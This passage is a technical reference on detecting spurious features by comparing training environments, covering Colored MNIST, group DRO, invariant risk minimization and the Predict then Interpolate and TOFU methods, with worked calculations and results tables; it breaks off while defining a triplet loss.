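# Finding spurious features by comparing training environments, and using them for out-of-distribution transfer

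## Why one dataset cannot show which features are spurious

Most photographs of camels show sand, and most photographs of cows show grass. A classifier is a program that learns from examples to label new inputs. If it is trained on ordinary photographs, it can score well by using the ground instead of the animal, but it will then fail on a cow at the beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) documented this failure in the recognition software of the time, which identified cows in alpine pastures but missed or mislabelled cows on beaches. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) still lists correlations between objects and their backgrounds among the systematic biases of newer vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together.

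Some remedies for spurious features compare data from different sources. When photographs come from several countries, for example, a researcher can check whether the correlation between grass and cows is equally strong in each. If it is not, a classifier that relies on grass to recognize cows is likely to fail elsewhere. This check requires data separated by country, so it cannot be done on a single pooled dataset, however large.

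### Instability and spuriousness

The label is what the classifier has to predict, and a feature is any property of the input that a classifier could compute, such as the colour of the ground or the outline of the animal in a photograph. An environment is a part of the training data collected under one set of circumstances, such as one hospital, place or period. A feature is stable if its relation to the label is the same in every environment, and unstable otherwise. (Many authors write "invariant" or "causal" for stable.) *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of two sets of photographs from different countries, with 80% of the cows on green pasture in one set and 90% in the other. Green ground predicts "cow" in both sets, but not equally well, so it is unstable.

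A spurious feature is one that predicts the label in the training data but that the classifier should not rely on. This definition includes a judgment about what the classifier should do, whereas in statistics a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, because it arose by chance or because a third variable drives both sides. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 65 papers and found very few that relied on a formal causal definition. The papers' objections were that a correlation was irrelevant to the task, that it failed on new data, that a human would not use it, or that it did social harm. One of their examples is a pneumonia detector that learned to recognize a metal token that radiology technicians place at the corner of the X-ray, in slightly different positions at different hospitals. All four objections apply to that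 detector, and they require different fixes.

A spurious relation can also be stable across environments. Bell and Wang give the example of the brightness of the night sky and the range of the tide. The phase of the moon drives both, so the link between them is spurious in the statistician's sense, but a model that predicted tides from moonlight might still do fairly well. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2026) describes the opposite case, where a relation central to the task is unstable. If hospitals apply different diagnostic criteria, they can give the same diseased lung different labels. The relation between disease and diagnosis then varies with the environment, and there may be no stable feature to find.

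Data can show that a feature's relation to the label changes between environments, but people have to decide whether the task should depend on that feature. Calling an unstable feature spurious also assumes that the environment does not directly affect the label.

### The same data with two opposite answers

*Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (Bao, Chang and Barzilay, 2022) uses coloured digits to illustrate why one dataset cannot show which features are spurious. Suppose that a digit's shape and colour are correlated in the training images but not in later ones. Colour is the spurious feature if the task is to read the digit, but shape is spurious if the task is to name the colour. The images are the same for both tasks, so a procedure that automatically removes colour will help a classifier read digits but leave it unable to name colours reliably.

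Labels cannot always show which feature is spurious, even though a colour namer's labels might be expected to follow colour more closely than shape. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which two processes with different stable features produce matching labels as well. The first process is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from a standard collection of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that shape agreed with the label 75% of the time. They coloured each image red or green so that colour agreed with the label in 80% of cases in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second process, which Lin and colleagues constructed, colour is the stable feature and shape the unstable one.

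| How often the feature agrees with the label | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST: shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colored MNIST: colour | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Flipped version: shape | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Flipped version: colour | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The pooled columns match, and so does the rest of the pooled distribution. In both versions, shape and colour both agree with the label in 63.75% of cases, only shape agrees in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. A learning algorithm given only the pooled examples therefore gets the same input from both versions and has to return the same classifier, which is wrong for at least one of them. More examples do not help, because the two processes produce the same distribution. Lin and colleagues also prove more generally that, for data mixed from several environments, another process can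 generate the same distribution of inputs and labels with different stable features.

Keeping the environments separate removes the ambiguity, because colour moves from 80% to 90% in one version and stays at 85% in the other. Two environments are enough for this small example, but richer data may need more, and the environments have to differ in the right way. Arjovsky and colleagues note that two random halves of one dataset follow the same distribution, so comparing them doesn't show which features are spurious. They add that the common practice of shuffling data destroys the evidence. The original NIST digits came from different writers under different conditions, but the popular MNIST version shuffled the writers together, which removed any record of what was stable from one writer to the next.

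### Average loss, worst group and every environment

The usual way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over all $n$ training examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label, and $\ell$ the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Suppose a dataset has 500 cows and 500 camels, 95% of each stand on their usual ground, and the loss is 1 for each error and 0 for each correct prediction. A classifier that uses only the ground makes 50 errors, an average loss of 0.05. A classifier that uses only the animal, and is 90% accurate on any ground, makes 100 errors, an average loss of 0.10. Of the two, ERM selects the classifier that uses the ground, because its average loss is lower.

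Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) replaces the average with a maximum. It first divides the examples into groups, usually one for each combination of label and spurious feature, which is also how the survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write the objective as

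$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

where $\hat P_g$ is the set of training examples in group $g$. The inner maximum finds the group with the highest average loss, and the outer minimum adjusts the classifier to bring that loss down. This protects against every possible mixture of the groups, because the worst mixture always puts all its weight on a single group. In the invented example there are four groups. The classifier that looks at the ground gets every cow on sand wrong, so its worst-group loss is 1. The other classifier has a loss of 0.10 in every group, and group DRO prefers it.

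A suitable measure of success is worst-group accuracy, the classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. The classifier that uses the ground has a higher average accuracy than the one that uses the animal (95% versus 90%), but its worst-group accuracy is 0%, compared with 90% for the other. Researchers still use this measure. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the lowest accuracy among four groups of birds and backgrounds.

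Group DRO can form its groups only if the spurious feature is known. Using the training environments as groups instead can fail, even when they reveal the unstable feature. In Colored MNIST, a rule that follows colour alone is right 80% of the time in its worse environment, while a rule that follows shape alone is right 75% of the time in both (own calculation), so minimizing the error in the worst environment favours colour. Arjovsky and colleagues give a general reason for this. Under mild conditions, this kind of robust training amounts to minimizing some weighted average of the errors in the training environments, and a feature that reduces the error in every environment also reduces any such average.

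Invariant risk minimization (IRM), their own proposal, asks for a representation, that is, an encoding of the input, on which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every environment. With $\Phi$ for the representation, $w$ for the classifier on top of it, and $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, the problem is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \; \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi) \;\text{ for every training environment } e$$

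Suppose that $\Phi$ keeps only the ground, that cows and camels are equally common, and that 80% of each stand on their usual ground in the first environment and 90% in the second. The best classifier then gives a photograph with grass an 80% chance of showing a cow in the first environment and a 90% chance in the second (own calculation). No single $w$ can produce both probabilities, so the constraint rules out this $\Phi$. The constraint is hard to impose on a neural network because it contains an optimization problem for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues so instead trained with a penalty that measures how far a fixed classifier is from the best one.

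In the 2019 Colored MNIST experiment, empirical risk minimization (ERM) reached 87.4% accuracy in the two training environments but 17.1% in a test environment where colour matched the label only 10% of the time. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in testing. An oracle model, given grey digits so that it could not use colour, reached 73.5% and 73.0%. In 2022, Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and added a flipped version in which shape, instead of colour, was unreliable in the test environment.

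| Test accuracy in Lin and colleagues (2022) | Colored MNIST | Flipped version |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Environments inferred from pooled data | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Oracle using only the stable feature | 72.1% | 85.0% |

ERM does well on the flipped version only because colour, the stronger predictor there, is also the stable one. The second row is the method from *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), which infers the environments using a classifier assumed to have learned the spurious feature. That assumption holds on one dataset and fails on the other. Only IRM, which received the true environments, did well on both. But its practical objective is less reliable than these results suggest. In the experiments of *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), one kind of failure was clearest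 when colour was the stable feature. A second environment adds the information needed to tell which feature is spurious, but a particular training method may still fail to use it.

### The datasets

Researchers working on this problem often use the same five datasets. Bao and colleagues adapted each one to have at least two tasks and a pair of environments.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature | Environments in Bao and colleagues |
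|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Which digit the image shows | Colour | Colour agrees with the label in 80% or 90% of cases |
| Waterbirds | Kind of bird | Water or land background | Weaker or stronger link between bird and background |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender and other facial attributes | Older or younger faces |
| Beer Review | Positive or negative opinion of one aspect of a beer | An artificial word added to the text | The word agrees with the label in 80% or 90% of cases |
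| ASK2ME | Whether an abstract is informative on a given question | Mention of breast cancer | Weaker or stronger link between breast cancer and the label |

The Colored MNIST experiments replace the two-way label with five-way tasks, one on the even digits and one on the odd digits, each with five colours. The Beer Review tasks concern a beer's look, aroma and palate. In both datasets, the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time in the test environment, so a classifier that relies on it does worse than random guessing.

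Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Blond men are the rare group, appearing in 1,387 of 162,770 training images. Bao and colleagues train first on whether the person wears glasses, then turn to hair colour and check the result against 38 other attributes.

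ASK2ME consists of abstracts from the medical database PubMed. One task is to decide whether an abstract is informative about cancer risk for people who carry a gene mutation. The other is to decide whether it is informative about how common these carriers are in the general population. Neither question depends on which disease was studied. But earlier work found that performance varied by 12% between cancers, and Bao and colleagues attribute this variation to how the abstracts were collected.

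In Colored MNIST, Beer Review and Waterbirds, researchers added the spurious feature deliberately. This makes it easy to check whether a method has found it, but success on these datasets is weaker evidence that the method will work on data where nobody planned the spurious features. CelebA and ASK2ME are closer to that kind of data.

Experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA also showed a difficulty with group DRO. In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues trained standard image networks with ERM and measured 97.3% average accuracy but 60.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9% on Waterbirds but left it at 41.1% on CelebA. A large network can fit every training image, which brings the loss close to zero in every group, so minimizing the largest group loss has little effect. A strong penalty on large weights prevented this perfect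 fit. With the penalty, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, while ERM fell to 21.3% and 37.8%.

In 2026, Zaazou and Thomas passed 90% worst-group accuracy on a harder version of Waterbirds, whose training set has no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. Such a training set cannot separate bird from background, so they used synthetic images to do so. Increasing model size alone has not helped. In controlled comparisons of vision-language models in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026), larger versions on average gained 2.6% on ImageNet, a general recognition test, and lost 4.2% in worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, a test of spurious correlations.

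### An unseen environment or a new task

A researcher who knows which features are unstable can use that knowledge in two ways. One is to perform the same task in an unseen environment, such as diagnosing pneumonia in a hospital that contributed no training data. Arjovsky and colleagues judge success by the highest loss over all the environments that could arise. Slavutsky and Blei aim for good average performance over new environments, which allows them to handle hospitals with different diagnostic criteria. Both goals require a way of predicting the label that carries over to new environments.

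The other purpose is to protect a new task that shares the spurious feature. Bao and colleagues give the example of moving from classifying camels and cows to classifying sheep and antelopes. The old task, called the source task, has data from several environments. The new one, the target task, has only inputs and labels, so its data cannot show whether the background is spurious. A camel's hump does not help in recognizing a sheep, but what the source task shows about sand and grass still applies. The method cannot help when the two tasks share no spurious features, but Bao and colleagues expect overlap to be common because the same gender bias appears in both sentiment analysis and abusive language detection.

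## Testing a classifier from one environment on another

Protecting a new task and coping with an unseen environment both require finding the unstable features first. One way is to train a classifier in one environment and examine its mistakes in another. Suppose that 90% of cows stand on grass in one country and 80% in a second. A classifier trained in the first country gives grass slightly too much weight for the second, and the cows it misses there will mostly be those standing on something else. Among its mistakes, grass is a poor predictor of cows and may even predict their absence.

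*Predict then Interpolate* (Bao, Chang and Barzilay, 2021) builds a training method on this idea. The method sorts examples by whether a classifier trained on another environment got them right, then uses the sorted sets as groups for group DRO. It doesn't require anyone to name or annotate the spurious feature. On Colored MNIST, it roughly matched an oracle. The paper also proves a theorem to explain why the method works, but the theorem describes a slightly different procedure from the one used in the experiments, and the difference affects when we can expect the method to succeed.

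### Why the environments make poor groups

When the environments themselves are the groups, group DRO learns to rely more on colour than on shape in Colored MNIST, because it protects only against mixtures of those groups. Colour agrees with the label in 80% to 90% of the examples in any such mixture, and it would be useless only if agreement fell to 50%. The same problem arises whenever the unstable feature is positively correlated with the label in every training environment. Dividing each environment by label does not help, since colour still agrees with the label at least 80% of the time in each of the smaller groups.

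Later experiments showed the same failure. In *Discovering Environments with XRM* (2023), Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues tested group DRO on a version of Colored MNIST. With the original environments, its worst-group accuracy was 10.1%, no better than ERM's. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025), ERM, IRM and group DRO all did worse than random guessing on Colored MNIST after training on two environments.

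Group DRO therefore needs at least one group in which the correlation is reversed. If colour usually disagrees with the label in one group and usually agrees in another, there is some mixture of the two in which colour does not predict the label, and a classifier that relies on colour will do badly on at least one of the groups. The examples that a classifier trained on another environment gets wrong can form such a group.

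### The three stages

Let $E_1,\dots,E_n$ be the training environments. The method of Bao and colleagues has three stages:

1. For each environment $E_i$, train a classifier $f_i$ on that environment alone, by ordinary ERM. These classifiers may use any correlation they find.
2. For each pair of different environments, run $f_i$ on $E_j$ and split $E_j$ into a correct set $E_j^{i\checkmark}$, the examples that $f_i$ labels correctly, and a mistake set $E_j^{i\times}$, the examples that it gets wrong.
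3. Train a new classifier on all of these sets with group DRO.

With $P_j^{i\checkmark}$ and $P_j^{i\times}$ for the distributions of examples in the correct and mistake sets, the third stage solves

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{P\in\mathcal P} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big], \qquad \mathcal P=\{P_j^{i\checkmark},\,P_j^{i\times} : i\neq j\}$$

Each ordered pair of environments contributes two sets, so two environments give four sets and three give twelve (own calculation). The "interpolate" in the title refers to mixtures of these sets, and group DRO protects against all such mixtures.

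$f_i$ should be tested on data it has not seen. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that networks that relied on a spurious feature often still reached perfect accuracy on the rare groups in their training set, because they had overfitted to those examples. The same networks did poorly on the rare groups in new data. Splitting an environment with its own classifier could therefore leave the mistake set almost empty.

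The second stage extends to regression, where the model predicts a number and a threshold on the squared error can separate good predictions from bad ones. Bao and colleagues also suggest refining the groups by repeating the first two stages with the new sets as environments, but they tested only the basic version. In 2022, Bao and colleagues used the same split to learn an encoding of the unstable features with a triplet loss.

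### A worked example

The 2021 paper illustrates the method with two binary features and a binary label. The stable feature $x_1$ matches the label $y$ in 80% of cases in both environments. The unstable feature $x_2$ matches $y$ in 100% of cases in $E_1$ and 90% in $E_2$.

In the first stage, $f_1$ learns to predict the label from $x_2$ alone, because $x_2$ always matches the label in $E_1$. In the second stage, it therefore misclassifies exactly the examples from $E_2$ in which $x_2$ does not match the label. The results for 1,000 examples from $E_2$ are as follows (own calculation).

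| Stable feature | Unstable feature | Examples | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the label | Agrees | 720 | Correct |
| Disagrees | Agrees | 180 | Correct |
| Agrees | Disagrees | 80 | Mistake |
| Disagrees | Disagrees | 20 | Mistake |

The correlation between the unstable feature and the label is +1 in the correct set and −1 in the mistake set. The stable feature agrees with the label in 80% of the examples in each set (720 of 900 and 80 of 100). If the two sets get equal weight, the unstable feature agrees with the label half the time and carries no information about the label, while the stable feature still agrees with it 80% of the time.

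Group DRO learns the right classifier here without needing those weights. A classifier that follows $x_2$ is right on every example in the correct set and wrong on every example in the mistake set, so its worst accuracy is 0%. One that follows $x_1$ is 80% accurate on both. Bao and colleagues prove that the classifier with the best worst-case performance on these two sets uses only $x_1$.

The method also runs $f_2$ on $E_1$. In $E_2$ the unstable feature is still the better predictor (90% against 80%), so $f_2$ predicts from it whenever the two features disagree. In $E_1$ that feature is always right, so $f_2$ makes no mistakes there and the fourth set is empty (own calculation). The method still works in this example because the mistakes of $f_1$ are enough, but the example shows that a classifier can get everything right in another environment while relying entirely on an unstable feature.

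### What the theorems guarantee

The general analysis covers two labels, 0 and 1. Proposition 1 describes the two sets that $f_i$ makes out of $E_j$, on the assumption that $f_i$ has learned the true probability $P_i(y\mid x_1,x_2)$ of each label in its own environment. The distribution of $E_j$, written $P_j$, is then a mixture of the correct set's distribution and the mistake set's. The correct set has weight $\alpha_j^i$, the share of $E_j$ that $f_i$ gets right, and the mistake set has the remaining weight. With $x$ for the pair of features, the two parts differ from $P_j$ by these factors:

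$$\frac{P_j^{i\checkmark}(x,y)}{P_j(x,y)}=\frac{P_i(y\mid x)}{\alpha_j^i}, \qquad \frac{P_j^{i\times}(x,y)}{P_j(x,y)}=\frac{1-P_i(y\mid x)}{1-\alpha_j^i}$$

Each example in $E_j$ counts towards the correct set in proportion to the probability that $f_i$ assigns to its true label, and towards the mistake set in proportion to the probability that $f_i$ assigns to the other label.

The split is degenerate in two cases. If $\alpha_j^i=0$, $f_i$ gets every example wrong. This happens when the unstable correlation is completely reversed between the environments, for instance if $x_2$ always agrees with the label in one and never in the other. An equal mixture of the original environments then removes the correlation, so no split is needed. If $\alpha_j^i=1$, $f_i$ gets every example right. Bao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that $f_i$ already ignores the unstable feature, which holds only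 for the weighted sets of Proposition 1. The algorithm's sets contain whole examples, and in the worked example $f_2$ gets all of $E_1$ right by using the unstable feature.

Theorem 1 gives the conditions under which the correlation is sure to flip. It uses the covariance, which is positive when a feature and the label tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. The theorem makes three assumptions in addition to that of Proposition 1:

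- Both labels are equally common in every distribution involved, including the correct and mistake sets, so that $f_i$ does equally well on each label.
- The stable and unstable features are independent given the label. Among cows, for example, knowing the shape of the animal says nothing about the ground.
- The unstable feature is equally common overall in the two environments.

Then, if $\mathrm{Cov}(X_2,Y;P_i) > \mathrm{Cov}(X_2,Y;P_j)$,

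$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_2,Y;P_j^{i\times}) < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Cov}(X_2,Y;P_i^{j\times}) > 0$$

If the correlation is positive in both environments, it is negative among the mistakes made by the classifier from the environment where the correlation is stronger. If the correlation is negative in both, it is positive among the other classifier's mistakes. Either way, some mixture of the four sets has a covariance of zero.

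When both features are yes-or-no and equally reliable for each label, the effect can be written out exactly (own calculation). Let the unstable feature agree with the label with probability $a$ in the environment where the classifier was trained and $b$ in the one where it is tested. Among the mistakes, weighted as in Proposition 1, the feature agrees with the label in a share of

$$\frac{b(1-a)}{b(1-a)+(1-b)a}$$

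This is below one half exactly when $b$ is smaller than $a$. The reliability of the stable feature cancels out of the formula, so under these assumptions the direction of the flip depends only on how the unstable feature changes between environments.

The independence assumption is a strong one. Colored MNIST satisfies it by construction, but Bao and colleagues concede that it may be too restrictive in practice. Theorem 2 drops it, along with the assumption that the unstable feature is equally common in both environments, and offers a bound in place of a definite sign. Let $C_i$ and $C_j$ be the covariances of the unstable feature and the label among the examples that $f_i$ gets right in $E_i$ and in $E_j$. If the covariance is higher in $E_i$ than in $E_j$ overall, as in Theorem 1, the published bound amounts to

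$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_2,Y;P_j^{i\times}) < (1-\alpha_j^i)\left(\frac{C_i}{\alpha_i^i}-\frac{C_j}{\alpha_j^i}\right)$$

with a matching lower bound for $P_i^{j\times}$. The coefficients appear to be wrong. At one step the proof divides each covariance by twice the share of examples in its set, where it should multiply. With that step corrected (own calculation), the bound becomes

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_2,Y;P_j^{i\times}) < \frac{\alpha_i^i\,C_i - \alpha_j^i\,C_j}{1-\alpha_j^i}$$

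The corrected bound is weak. In the worked example it is 0.25, the largest covariance two binary variables can have, while the true value is −0.25. So outside the conditions of Theorem 1, the theory gives little assurance that the correlation flips, and experiments are needed to check whether it does.

Even when the correlation flips, the third stage may not produce a classifier that ignores the unstable feature. Ideally, the method would minimize the loss on the mixture where the unstable correlation vanishes. The weights for that mixture are unknown, so the method minimizes the loss on the worst mixture instead. Bao and colleagues point out that this loss is only an upper bound on the ideal one. If the worst mixture is a different one, the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss may still use the unstable feature.

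### Best guesses and probabilities

The theory and the algorithm sort examples differently. Suppose $f_i$ gives the true label of a photograph a probability of 75%. Proposition 1 counts three quarters of that photograph towards the correct set and one quarter towards the mistake set, as if the classifier picked labels at random according to its probabilities. The algorithm uses only the label with the highest probability, here the true one, so it puts the whole photograph in the correct set. This makes no difference for $f_1$ in the worked example, which always gives one label a probability of 100%, but it can change the result completely for less certain classifiers.

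The calculations below, made for this reference, compare the two procedures on two cases. All features are yes-or-no, the stable and unstable features are independent given the label, and each classifier has learned the true probabilities in its own environment. Case A has the same reliabilities as Colored MNIST. In Case B, the stable feature is more reliable than the unstable one.

| | Case A | Case B |
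|---|---|---|
| Stable feature agrees with the label | 75% in both environments | 90% in both environments |
| Unstable feature agrees with the label | 90%, then 80% | 80%, then 70% |
| Feature that the best guesses follow | Unstable | Stable |
| Unstable feature agrees, among mistakes in environment 2: by best guess | 0% | 70% |
| The same, by probabilities | 4/13 (31%) | 7/19 (37%) |
| Unstable feature agrees, among mistakes in environment 1: by best guess | 0% | 80% |
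| The same, by probabilities | 9/13 (69%) | 12/19 (63%) |

In Case A, both classifiers follow the unstable feature whenever the two features disagree, so their mistakes are exactly the examples where that feature disagrees with the label. This reverses the feature's correlation with the label more completely than Theorem 1 guarantees. The reversal also occurs in both environments, whereas the theorem predicts a positive correlation among the mistakes in environment 1. The stable feature agrees with the label in 75% of the examples in every set, so Group DRO does best by following it, as desired.

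The third stage would do much worse with the weighted sets from the theory. Among the weighted mistakes in environment 1, the stable feature agrees with the label only 44% of the time, because many of those mistakes are examples where relying on the stable feature led the classifier to the wrong label. A classifier that follows the stable feature would do worse than chance on that set, and no classifier could exceed about 51% accuracy on all four sets. The upper bound is very loose here, and the algorithm works in Case A partly because it departs from the theory.

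The algorithm fails in Case B. Both classifiers follow the stable feature, so their mistakes are the examples where the stable feature is wrong. In environment 2, the unstable feature agrees with the label in 70% of the correct set and 70% of the mistake set, so comparing the sets doesn't reveal it. The classifier's probabilities contain information that its best guesses discard. Weighting with these probabilities, as in Proposition 1, lowers the agreement among the mistakes to 37%.

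A classifier that follows the stable feature has 0% accuracy on both mistake sets, while one that follows the unstable feature has at least 70% on all four sets. In the third stage, group DRO therefore produces a classifier that follows the unstable feature. In a new environment where that feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time, this classifier would be right 10% of the time. Ordinary training would have produced a better classifier, one that used the stable feature and was right in 90% of the training examples.

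The same error occurs on the flipped version of Colored MNIST, where colour is both stable and the stronger predictor. Best guesses follow colour, so group DRO produces a classifier that relies on shape. In all of these examples, the algorithm returns whichever feature the first classifiers ignored, whether or not it is stable. In Case A, even two environments with identical distributions would give the same split. Comparing environments makes it possible to tell Colored MNIST from its flipped version, but splitting by best guesses can lose the information needed to do so.

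The method therefore needs the first classifiers to rely on the unstable feature. According to Pezeshki and colleagues, any method that sorts examples by a classifier's errors needs that classifier to rely only on the spurious correlation. Related methods have similar limits. In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023), Chen, Bian and colleagues split graphs, such as molecules, by whether an assistant model classifies them correctly. They have to assume that the stable and spurious parts of a graph are not equally informative about the label, and they note that in practice it is usually unknown which is more informative. The method in *Let Samples Speak* (2025) assigns each example to the nearest class centre and compares that class with the true one. If the spurious feature is too weak, a class may have no mismatches, and the method leaves that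 class out of the calculation.

Unlike the ideal classifiers in these calculations, real networks also favour features that are easy to learn. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found that networks relied almost exclusively on the spurious feature when it was simple, such as the opacity of a watermark on photographs of faces. A simple unstable feature can therefore cause most of a network's mistakes even if it is somewhat less reliable than the stable one.

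An experiment by Pezeshki and colleagues supports this. Their method pools the data and sorts examples by the mistakes of two networks that it steers towards easily learned features. In one test, much like Case B, shape was the stable feature and agreed with the label 85% of the time, while colour agreed with it in 70% or 80% of the training data. The method reached 82% accuracy, close to the oracle's 85%. When colour was the stable feature, the method reached only 40% or 57%, depending on how strongly colour predicted the label, while ERM reached 75% and 85%. The networks' mistakes depended on which feature was easier to learn, and the method succeeded when that feature was also the unreliable one.

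### The 2021 experiments on digits and beer reviews

Bao and colleagues first tested their method on data to which they had added a spurious feature. Their Colored MNIST had ten labels and ten colours, and the label matched the digit in 75% of images. The colour in Colored MNIST and the artificial word in Beer Review agreed with the label as often as in their later transfer experiments. The oracle was a group DRO model that used the known spurious feature to define its groups.

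| Test accuracy in 2021 | ERM | Group DRO on environments and labels | IRM | Predict then Interpolate | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 14.25% | 21.06% | 13.13% | 69.68% | 71.60% |
| Beer Review: look | 60.96% | 62.75% | 63.31% | 70.66% | 73.51% |
| Beer Review: aroma | 51.99% | 53.39% | 53.25% | 67.35% | 69.99% |
| Beer Review: palate | 46.69% | 46.35% | 44.09% | 61.51% | 66.33% |

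Random guessing scores about 10% on the digits and 50% on the reviews. In a separate run that also recorded computing time, the method reached 71.56% on the digits, compared with 12.89% for IRM and 70.04% for the oracle. The method is very unlikely to be better than the oracle, which is given the spurious feature, so differences of a point or two between runs probably mean little. The method took about 12 minutes, compared with 3 for ERM and 17 for group DRO on the environments.

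IRM's score is well below the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported for their two-label version. The ten-label task is different, but the choice of settings also affected the score. Researchers choose each method's settings, such as the weight of IRM's penalty, by checking accuracy on validation data. In the table, these data come from a training environment, where using colour improves accuracy. When Bao and colleagues took the validation data from the test environment instead, IRM rose to 45.41% on the digits, while their own method stayed at 69.44%. The test environment is not available for choosing settings in real use, so their method's insensitivity to the source of the validation data is a considerable advantage.

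They also measured how strongly the spurious feature correlated with the label in the sets that the first classifier made from the second environment.

| Correlation of spurious feature and label | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Correct set | Mistake set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| Beer Review: look | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.83 | −0.80 |
| Beer Review: aroma | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.92 | −0.93 |
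| Beer Review: palate | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.92 |

With ten labels, the correlation of −0.10 for the digits is close to the minimum of −0.11, which occurs when colour never matches the label and is otherwise random. Best guesses that follow colour would give −0.11 in the mistake set, while the weighting in Proposition 1 would give about +0.20, with no reversal (own calculations). The measured value therefore fits the best guesses, which makes Colored MNIST an instance of Case A, where the method works for a reason that the theorem does not cover.

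On the aroma reviews, the researchers varied how often the artificial word agreed with the opinion, from 80% to 89%, which gave 45 pairs of environments. The final classifier did better when the word was less reliable and when the gap between the two environments was wider.

### The 2021 experiments on abstracts and faces

The other two tests used existing attributes to divide the data into environments and checked whether the method also removed reliance on attributes that nobody had specified. For the ASK2ME task on cancer risk, one environment contained the abstracts about breast cancer and the other contained the rest. Bao and colleagues computed worst-group accuracy for each of 17 disease attributes and averaged the results.

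The method averaged 74.14% across the 17 attributes, against 67.34% for group DRO on environments and labels, 57.86% for IRM and 54.80% for ERM. It did better than group DRO on 13 attributes, tied on two and did worse on two (own count). One of the ties was on kidney cancer, where both scored 50%. All five methods' scores on that attribute are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that the worst group held very few abstracts.

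For CelebA, the task was to tell blond from dark hair, with photographs of women as one environment and photographs of men as the other. Averaged over all attributes, the new method's worst-group accuracy was 87.04%, compared with 84.25% for group DRO, 78.51% for IRM and 60.06% for ERM. Most of the lead over group DRO comes from one attribute: when photographs were grouped by whether the person has a goatee, group DRO scored 0% and the new method 91.63%. Without that attribute, the lead shrinks from 2.8 points to about 0.5 (own calculation).

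CelebA also violates the theory's assumption that both labels are equally common. Blond hair appears in 24% of the photographs of women and 2% of those of men. The classifier trained on men labelled every woman dark-haired, so its mistake set contained all the blond women and its correct set all the dark-haired ones. Group DRO would already form these groups from gender and hair colour. The classifier trained on women was more useful because it divided the photographs of men into sets with opposite correlations between hair colour and 22 of 38 other attributes.

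## Turning mistakes into a representation of the unstable feature

Correct and mistake sets apply only to the task and dataset they came from. If a classifier that tells cows from camels mislabels cows on sand, the sets separate those cows from the cows on grass. But they can't sort photographs of sheep and antelopes, because the classifier can only output "cow" or "camel", so it gets all of them wrong. To use the discovery on another task, we need a function that takes any photograph and returns information about the ground.

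In 2022, Bao and colleagues trained such a function as the source stage of a method called TOFU (Transfer OF Unstable features). The function is an encoder, a neural network that turns each input into a list of numbers. This list is the unstable-feature representation, and inputs with similar unstable features should get similar lists, whatever else they contain. The first two stages of the 2021 method produce the correct and mistake sets, and a new third step trains the encoder on them.

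### The triplet loss

Each training step takes a pair of environments, $E_i$ and $E_j$, and one label, such as "cow". It draws two batches, $A$ and $B$, from the cows in $E_j$ that the classifier $f_i$ got right, and one batch, $M$, from the cows that it got wrong. The encoder $f_Z$ processes all three batches. With $\bar f_Z(A)$ for the average of its outputs over batch $A$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L(A,B,M)=\max\Big(0,\;\delta+\big\lVert \bar f_Z(A)-\bar f_Z(B)\big\rVert^2-\big\lVert \bar f_Z(A)-\bar f_Z(M)\big\rVert^2\Big)$$

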